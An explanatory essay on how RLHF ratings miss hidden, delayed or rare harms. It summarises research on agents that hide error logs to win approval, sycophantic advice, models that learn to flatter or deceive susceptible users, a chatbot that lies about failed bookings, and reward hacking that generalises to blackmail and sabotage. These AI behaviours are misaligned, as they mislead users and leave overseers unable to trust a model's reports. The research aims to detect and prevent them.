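On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, as OpenAI describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Only a few specialists may be able to judge a given research-level manuscript, and they may need weeks to do it. If ordinary users voted on these papers, their votes would mainly reflect whether a text looked like good mathematics.

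Specialists reading the manuscripts with Lean proofs can concentrate on whether the formal statements match the claims and whether the results are interesting. Experts still have to check every step of the others, and a model can produce manuscripts faster than experts can check them. Most medical and legal answers are more like the manuscripts without Lean proofs, because no formal statement captures everything that matters about a patient or a client.

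## What do ratings miss when the harm is hidden or comes later?

People who rate an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often see only part of its work. The agent may run dozens of commands and then write a two-line summary, and the rater may see only the summary. A rater can read every word of a model's advice and still not know what will happen when somebody follows it.

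Hidden harm and later harm call for different remedies. If an agent deletes a file and doesn't mention it, the evidence already exists when the rater votes, and a fuller record would reveal it. But if a user takes bad advice and loses a friend a month later, no record could have shown the rater that loss, because it had not happened yet.

### Voting on what probably happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did (partial observability). In one of its examples, ChatGPT users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer without seeing the web pages the model read to write it.

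In their model, an agent's run is a sequence of situations s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Several different runs can leave the same log, so the rater has to guess which one took place. Let B(s′ | o) be the probability the rater gives to run s′ after seeing the observation o. The rater's estimate of the run's value is then an average over all the runs that might lie behind the log:

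G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with these estimates in place of the true values. Standard RLHF treats the votes as if raters had seen everything. With unlimited votes, it therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximize its average. The agent gets the same credit for a bad run as for a good one if both leave the same log. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee that votes on complete runs identify the best behaviour does not apply here, because it assumes that raters see the complete runs.

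### A failure that leaves no trace

In one example from Lang and colleagues' paper, an agent sets up a computer's graphics card. It first installs the drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that lets other programs use the card for calculations. The log normally records successes and errors, but the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation adds 10, while a failed CUDA attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure harms the user further, since she won't know that anything needs fixing. Lang and colleagues leave the size of this extra penalty open, so suppose it is 3 points. Suppose also that when the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, and a 75% chance that it stopped after the drivers.

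| What happens after the agent installs the drivers | What the log shows | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the agent logs the error | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | One success | −7 | −1 |
| The agent stops | One success | 1 | −1 |

The estimate of −1 is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−7). If the rater compares an open failure with a hidden one, the hidden one scores 3 points higher and gets 95% of the votes. If she had seen the full record, she would have chosen the open failure 95% of the time. The detection rate on such a pair is therefore 5%, even though the rater is attentive, understands the log and wants the right thing.

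In this version of the example, CUDA installs successfully half the time. The table compares three ways the agent could behave, first by their true value and then by the rater's estimates at two levels of suspicion.

| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Estimated average, 25% suspicion | Estimated average, 75% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Try CUDA and log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
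| Try CUDA and hide any error | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If the rater believes that 25% of such short logs conceal a failure, training favors the agent that hides errors. It favors open logging only if the rater believes the share is above 62.5%. For the trained agent, the true share is 100%, because it always tries CUDA and so every log that stops at the drivers conceals a failure. Raters who found this out would change their votes, but a reward model trained on the old votes would keep rewarding the agent for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy between estimated and true averages disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the rest, a case they call unrealistic.

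More suspicion can also make training worse. Suppose CUDA installs only 30% of the time. Installing the drivers and then trying CUDA is worth 0.5 points on average, so the agent should install only the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But stopping there leaves a short log, and a rater with 75% suspicion gives a short log −5. Training now favours trying CUDA, even though it isn't worth trying, because the attempt adds a log entry that removes the rater's suspicion.

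### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparing the rater's errors on an agent's runs with those on the runs of a reference agent, here one that is best by true value. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short of the true value, or zero if it doesn't.

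An agent shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference agent and looks better to the rater. The agent that hides errors fits this definition. Its estimated average is 5 but its true average is 2, so its overestimation error is 3. The agent that logs everything has no overestimation error.

An agent overjustifies when its average underestimation error is lower than the reference agent's but its true value is also lower. The agent that makes a pointless attempt at CUDA fits this definition, because the rater no longer underestimates it by 6 points but the user is half a point worse off. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

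Their main theorem compares an agent that is best according to RLHF but not actually best with one that is actually best but not according to RLHF. Relative to the second agent, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation, that votes follow the estimates as described, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds the best behaviour for the reward it has learned.

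The proof uses the fact that, for any agent, the estimated average minus the true average equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The agent that RLHF prefers looks better than the truly best agent but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation because the agent also looks better, or less underestimation error, which is overjustification because the agent is also worse.

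None of this shows how often the problem occurs. The theorem doesn't apply when the log contains enough information for the best behaviour under RLHF to also be the best under the true values. The word "deceptive" also doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive. An agent that discards error messages out of habit, because training rewarded runs in which it did so, meets the definition, as does one that plans to look successful. The second half of the definition is necessary because Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the truly best agent looks better than it is, so a flattering log is not enough to show that training went wrong.

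Some of the model's assumptions are generous. Its raters make random mistakes only in the way the formula describes, and they weigh every possible run correctly by its probability. The log depends only on the state of the computer, whereas real agents also write their own reports and could simply claim success, a possibility Lang and colleagues leave out. When they simulated the installation examples, the behaviour that training selected switched at the predicted levels of suspicion, with four exceptions in a second example. These simulations confirm the calculation but don't measure what real raters believe. The argument also extends to direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same votes.

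### When modelling the rater's view helps

If developers know what raters see and what they infer from it, they can treat each vote as a judgment of what the rater believes happened, rather than of what actually happened. Lang and colleagues do this by fitting the reward so that the raters' estimates of a run's value, rather than its true value, explain their votes.

Their second installation example shows this. An agent installs Python and then tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no entry in the log, so it looks the same as skipping NumPy. The agent can also print a long report, which the user would prefer not to see. A run scores 6 points if both installations succeed without the report, 1 if the agent stops after Python and 0 if NumPy fails. Suppose the report takes 1 point off a successful run and NumPy installs half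 the time. Trying to install NumPy then averages 3 points without the report and 2.5 with it.

A sceptical rater who sees no mention of NumPy thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is installed, so she values that log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. Quiet installation therefore seems worth only 0.75 on average, and standard RLHF selects the long report. If she is trusting and puts the chance at 90%, the same log is worth 5.5 to her, and RLHF selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy. A learner that has the sceptical rater's 10% estimate can correct for it. Comparisons with other runs show that Python alone is worth 1 point, so the learner can solve 1.5 = 1 + 0.1 × (value added by NumPy) to find that NumPy adds 5 points.

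The correction fails when the votes don't contain the necessary information. A change in the values of runs doesn't affect the votes if, for every log, it averages to zero over the runs the rater thinks could have produced that log. Lang and colleagues prove that when raters' beliefs are known, the votes determine the value of every run, up to a constant, if and only if changing the rewards for individual situations can't produce such a change.

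The CUDA example doesn't meet this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, her votes show only that their values average 11. Both values could be 11, or success could be worth 1 with normal logging and 21 with errors discarded. A learner that inferred 1 and 21 would give the agent that hides errors an average value of 7 and the one that shows them −1.5. It would then train the agent to hide its failures, even with a perfect model of the rater.

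In four small experiments with simulated raters, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the votes left the values ambiguous. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values if there is no such ambiguity. When the values are ambiguous, some that fit the votes lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

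Outside such examples, nobody can list what a rater believes about every possible run of an agent, and these beliefs differ between raters. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them, or combining many cheap ratings with some expensive ones from people who see everything. Often it may be simpler to change what the rater sees. If the log had listed the agent's commands as well as their output, it would have included the instruction to discard errors, though the rater would still have had to read that line and know what it does.

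### Advice that people like

When a model gives advice, the rater has already seen everything the model did, so a complete log does not help. The missing information is what the user does afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in people in conflict with someone they know, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people who answered similar questions. One set of prompts came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of the cases where readers had judged the poster at fault. Another set described harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's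 signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read one AI-written reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

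Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and whether they would apologise, try to improve the situation or change something about themselves. They also rated the AI. The table compares the average scores of people who got a sycophantic reply and people who got a critical one. The ratings of the AI come from an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covers the live chat and one of the imagined-dispute experiments.

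| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

A company that monitored only the measures in the last four rows would conclude that the sycophantic model was better in every respect. Continued use, like ratings, would favour that model. Participants did not notice the bias either, and described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the other experiment with imagined disputes, the effects on participants' judgement were stronger among those who thought their adviser more objective. Telling people that the reply came from an AI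 rather than a person did not measurably change the effects, nor did making the tone warmer or more neutral.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at why people became less willing to make amends. The sycophantic chatbot's messages were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a feature of the text that raters could check for if they knew it mattered.

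The size of the effects is uncertain for two main reasons. First, the critical chatbot was not neutral, since it was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Flattery may have made people more stubborn, criticism may have made them more contrite, or both. A third group talking to a balanced chatbot would help to separate these explanations. Second, participants stated their intentions straight after the conversation, and the experiments didn't follow up on whether they apologised. It is also unclear how many of them ought to have apologised, because the live chat dealt with ambiguous conflicts. Still, the random assignment establishes that the same change in a chatbot's answers can raise its ratings and lower people's willingness to repair a relationship.

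### Thumbs-up ratings before and after users act

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, among others, examines whether people in ordinary use also approve of answers that may harm them. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls users disempowered if a conversation leaves them with false beliefs or with value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act in ways that don't fit their values.

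The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript whether any of this had happened, so they mainly classified the potential for it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations unlikely to have that potential, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each of three categories. For example, it rated failing to correct a wrong statistic as mild reality distortion and confirming a user's delusion as severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, although that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

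The researchers separately looked for signs of actualised disempowerment, their term for cases where the potential had become real. The signs included users acting on a false belief, or sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

The ratings come from another sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The baseline in the table is the share of thumbs-up clicks across that sample. The frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the December conversations.

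| Category | Example of severe potential | Frequency of severe potential | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs of real distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusional belief | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on Claude for moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
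| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Users gave risky conversations better ratings than average in every category, and the pattern held when the researchers looked at different subjects separately. Approval was lower in conversations where users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them, but the researchers often identified real distortion of actions or values by the user's own expressions of regret. Someone who writes "I should have listened to my intuition" is likely to click thumbs-down as well. The lower approval therefore shows that people mark a conversation down when they recognise a mistake, but it doesn't show how often they recognise one.

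Reality distortion is the most important exception for anyone relying on later ratings. Some users came to believe in conspiracies against them, and confronted people or ended relationships as a result. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Approval of conversations with signs of real distortion stayed above the baseline, presumably because these users thought Claude had helped them see the truth. They would have no reason to change their ratings later if they still held the false belief.

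These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and Anthropic notes that especially good and especially bad conversations are probably over-represented. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations during the year, but this may partly reflect changes in who gave feedback and why. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to report them, so other conversations make up a larger share of the sample. A thumbs click also covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who acted on the advice, regretted it and never came back left no later rating.

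*Who's in Charge?* also tests whether a reward model passes this approval on to training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, for example by asking Claude what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated up to 32 answers per conversation, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best one (best-of-N selection). Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it also did little to filter them out.

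### Asking for the rating afterwards

To avoid rating advice too early, developers could wait and ask for a hindsight rating, which a person gives after learning what followed from the advice. But waiting is slow, and it would be unethical to let people suffer from bad advice to collect better ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences and shows them to the rater before asking for a judgement.

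In their main setting, a shopping chatbot advises a customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, so the customer has to ask about them. The researchers score the outcome by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest one is $400 scores 0.8.

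A customer who rates a chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict how satisfied she will be, and the chatbot's answers shape that prediction. The chatbot can raise its rating by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. If the rating comes after a simulated purchase, the claim no longer helps, because the simulator works out the outcome without relying on the chatbot's description. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need to be perfect, because its mistakes don't depend on how the chatbot words its answers.

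That argument covers exaggeration, but a chatbot could still exploit a simulator's mistakes in other ways, because its advice affects what the user does. If a simulator wrongly predicted that a herbal remedy cures migraine, a chatbot could earn good hindsight ratings by recommending the remedy to everyone, even in measured language. This problem hardly arises in the shopping task, because each product's features determine the outcome.

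The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes, so no human votes entered the training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell and ended below 0, the score for a customer who bought nothing. With hindsight ratings, both rose. Results for restaurant recommendations and course advice followed the same pattern.

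Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online and gave each person a shopping task with a stated requirement. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

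| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows what an ordinary satisfaction survey would have found. With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference of 0.05 points is only about a third of its standard error, too small to tell the two chatbots apart. After people learned the outcome, their ratings of the two chatbots differed by more than five standard errors. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

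The benefits of hindsight ratings seemed to carry over to other tasks, though less strongly. On a standard test, the average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. A measure of sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings, and rose to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

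These results are good, but the problem suits the method unusually well. The requirement was explicit, one fact decided whether the purchase met it, and the researchers revealed that fact within minutes. Participants were also shopping to meet somebody else's needs, so they had no stake in believing they had chosen well. A person who has ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may be much less willing to conclude the advice was bad.

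### Harm that hindsight does not reach

Hindsight ratings can also help with hidden actions. When the user of the installation agent later starts a program that needs CUDA, she will discover that CUDA is missing. If she connects this to the agent's silent log, her hindsight rating will be lower than her first one. But if the agent had deleted an old backup, she might not notice until she needed it, perhaps years later.

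An invented example gives an idea of how often users have to make this connection. Suppose raters prefer sound advice to flattering advice 35% of the time when they don't know the consequences, and 90% of the time when they do. If they learn of the consequences and trace them to the advice in a share h of cases, the detection rate is

d = 0.9h + 0.35(1 − h)

This reaches one half at h = 0.27. If users trace the harm in only 10% of cases, the detection rate is about 40%, and hindsight ratings still favour flattery, though less strongly than immediate ratings do.

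Slow effects keep h low. Someone who skips a medical check-up on a chatbot's advice may find out only years later that it was a mistake, after the developers have replaced the model. A simulation removes the wait, but it can show the rater only effects that the simulator can predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. A simulator for relationship advice, for example, would have to predict how two people will treat each other for months, not just look up a feature as a shopping simulator does.

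Harm to other people may never lower the user's rating. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the person who gets no apology doesn't rate the chatbot's advice. The user may be content because the advice convinced her that she was in the right. Asking her again a year later would then measure the effect of the flattery a second time. The other person's opinion would be more informative, but a chatbot company has no way to ask for it and couldn't simply take that person's side either.

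Users may feel a harm and want to report it but be unable to trace it to the chatbot. Suppose a man follows a chatbot's advice to take a harder line with his manager and doesn't get a promotion that year. He can't know whether a softer approach would have worked, so he has no good reason to blame the chatbot. If the chatbot gave a thousand people the harder advice and another thousand the softer advice, a difference in promotion rates could reveal the harm, even though none of them could have reported it in a rating.

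## What do ratings miss about rare users and unrated situations?

A model can treat a few people badly with almost no effect on its average rating. A company that suspects this can examine those people's conversations separately if it knows who they are. It has less evidence about situations in which nobody has rated the model. For example, a million ratings of chat answers contain no direct evidence about what the model does when it can send money from a bank account.

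### One conversation in 10,000

Suppose a model encourages a user's delusion in one conversation in 10,000, and raters who see such a conversation flag it 20% of the time. The chance that a randomly chosen rating is a justified flag is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 0.00002. The chance that 10,000 ratings contain no such flag is

(1 − 0.00002)^10,000 ≈ 0.82

The company would need about 150,000 ratings for a 95% chance of at least one justified flag. It would then have to distinguish that flag from the unrelated ones. If raters also flag 1% of ordinary conversations for other reasons, 150,000 ratings would contain about 1,500 of those flags and about three justified ones.

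Ratings accumulate slowly because users rate few answers. Nam and colleagues found a 0.6% rating rate in Google's logs, and at that rate it would take 25 million answers to collect 150,000 ratings. If each conversation had one answer, the model would have encouraged delusions in about 2,500 conversations by that point. About 15 of those conversations would have a rating, and three would have a flag.

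### Who clicks

The calculation assumes that people who rate are a random sample of users, which is unlikely. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people leave feedback mainly when they are very satisfied or very dissatisfied. In one deployed system they cite, 34% of the feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of the answers were good. The example comes from their own earlier publication, so it is not independent evidence.

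A short formula explains how such a gap can arise. If a share q of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click at rates r₊ and r₋, the positive share of clicks is

q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

If 83% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely to click, only 34% of clicks are positive. The result would also be 34% if half the users were satisfied and dissatisfied users were 1.9 times as likely to click, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the proportion of positive clicks. Complaints don't always outnumber positive ratings, since about three-quarters of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024.

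Morandi and Viswanathan tested a correction on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of users' true satisfaction. They simulated which users would click, at increasing levels of bias. The plain average of the simulated feedback missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic and used rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click came within 4 to 13 points. Versions without those assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points. The researchers think companies can get these assumptions from their own feedback counts. By the formula above, however, those counts depend on both how many users are satisfied and how readily users click, so a company would also need outside information, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

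Even a perfect correction would recover only the average satisfaction of all users. Someone who enjoyed being flattered would count as satisfied, and a small group that the model treats badly would still have little effect on the average.

### Learning which users to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback could produce behaviour that appears only with a small group of users. They used simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

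| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket or reservation, though the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
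| Politics | An opinion on a contested issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all of these conversations. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, which were other language models instructed to rate its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then trained the model to give more answers like the first group and fewer like the second. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

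People in therapy-like conversations are unlikely to all reward encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users were susceptible, meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising everyone else properly.

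The researchers also compared how one model, trained with 10% susceptible users, answered two versions of the same man. In both versions, he had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and asked whether a small dose would help him get through the working week. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urged him to find other ways to cope when the profile described him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family.

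Choosing the best-rated conversations as examples may give a small group of users disproportionate influence. Suppose a company selected the top-rated sixteenth of conversations across all users. If 2% of users were susceptible and every harmful answer to them was selected, they would supply about a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs ratings could have a similar effect if they come mostly from people with strong reactions.

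If a model started giving harmful encouragement to a small group of susceptible users, its average approval could rise slightly. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total, and approve of sound advice 50% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Switching them from sound advice to encouragement would raise overall approval by 0.8 percentage points, which the company would see as a slight improvement. Reading conversations would be more likely to reveal the problem, provided the reader recognised the harm. In a random sample of 150 conversations, there is a 95% chance that at least one involves a susceptible user.

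### How a model can tell users apart

Describing a user as gullible gives the model an unusually clear hint, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullible people. In another version, there were no profiles and the users' messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed after two. When the opening messages were identical, so that only the later conversation could reveal which users were susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

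A made-up example shows roughly how strong a cue must be. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. Encouragement then raises the average rating only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a cue must be about 98 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A profile written to describe a gullible person can be that informative, but a single message from a real user rarely will be. The ratios for independent cues multiply, so five cues that are each two and a half times as common among susceptible users would be just about enough, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations could have many more.

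These models behaved as an approval-seeking model would, but the results of the colour experiment could also come from a habit of responding to the word "red" with encouragement. Such a habit would harm the same users, but it would stop winning approval as soon as people who like red began to reward honesty.

### Tests and filters that missed the problem

Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests, one with quiz questions and one asking for feedback on a piece of work, and a test that counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences. Scores often stayed the same even when every user in training was susceptible. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. One reason is that the test prompts didn't contain the profiles that set off the harmful answers. Yet the learned behaviour extended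 beyond the training conversations. The model trained in the advice setting, for example, also lied about failed bookings.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to prevent the harm. The researchers used examples from HH-RLHF and another public dataset, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data in some runs. The therapy model still learned to encourage harmful habits, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the added data had worked.

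Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These methods often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned from the remaining borderline ones.

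In the booking setting, filtering replaced one form of deception with another. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through, probably because a question about the weather looks harmless.

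### From simulated to real users

Williams and colleagues meant their experiments to show that targeting can emerge, and did not estimate how often it does. Targeting was easier in these experiments than it would be in a real product because the booking tool always failed, users in the advice setting had a good experience after doing something harmful, and most of the profiles separated the two groups clearly. A language model's guess at how a gullible person would rate an answer may also differ from the rating such a person would give.

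No later study appears to have tested the targeting effect with real users. Williams and colleagues explain that such a test would be expensive and could be unethical, since the model would have to keep talking to vulnerable people while it learned to exploit them. They cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but that study didn't examine whether a model treats different people differently, and its reading results have since been questioned. Paid raters also differ from users because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that raters share but can't single out individuals.

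Data from real products can indicate how common vulnerable users are. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a user facing several crises at once, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. The risk of disempowerment was higher in those conversations, and it was concentrated in subjects like relationships and health. These figures don't establish that Claude had learned to target anyone, because people in a crisis ask different questions, and a model that treated everyone alike could still do them more harm. To detect targeting, a company could send the model the same question with different user histories and compare the answers, as the researchers did with the man who had stopped taking methamphetamine.

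### Well behaved in chat, badly behaved elsewhere

Ratings from one kind of task may not predict behaviour in another, just as scores from CoinRun's training levels did not reveal what the agent would do when the coin moved. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a language model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests it could pass by cheating (reward hacking). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. After the Anthropic team applied RLHF with chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

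Inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. It involves telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but without having to learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules, which may be why the wider misbehaviour doesn't follow.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced the tests for 103 programming problems with incorrect ones and gave the model hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then measured misbehaviour in simulated situations, including one where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being monitored and one where it could frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs on a combined measure of misalignment. Inoculation prompting lowered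 the scores to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Repairing the tests so that cheating was impossible also prevented the increase.

The researchers also tried to prepare the model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief in interviews and defended it in debates. But after it learned to reward hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of models that had never seen the documents. A rater who read only its answers about reward hacking would have concluded that the preparation had worked.

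Inoculation prompting has had mixed results elsewhere. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but gave harmful answers when a prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. Letting the model learn from its own answers, or including written reasoning in the training data, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Repairing the tests avoids this problem, but only for the ways of cheating that developers have found.

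### Misbehaviour that needs the right prompt

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing bad training examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on both code with hidden security flaws and helpful chat answers. They then asked general questions, such as what the model would wish for, and counted answers that were harmful or expressed malicious aims. Some prompts also asked for the answer in a Python template, which resembled the code in the training data.

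| Share of flawed code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, with Python template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% |

Without the template, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% flawed code. In a similar experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

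Further training on good chat answers did not reliably remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt had features of code. Something similar happened after Anthropic's chat-style RLHF, although Dubiński's models learned by imitating example answers, not from a reward.

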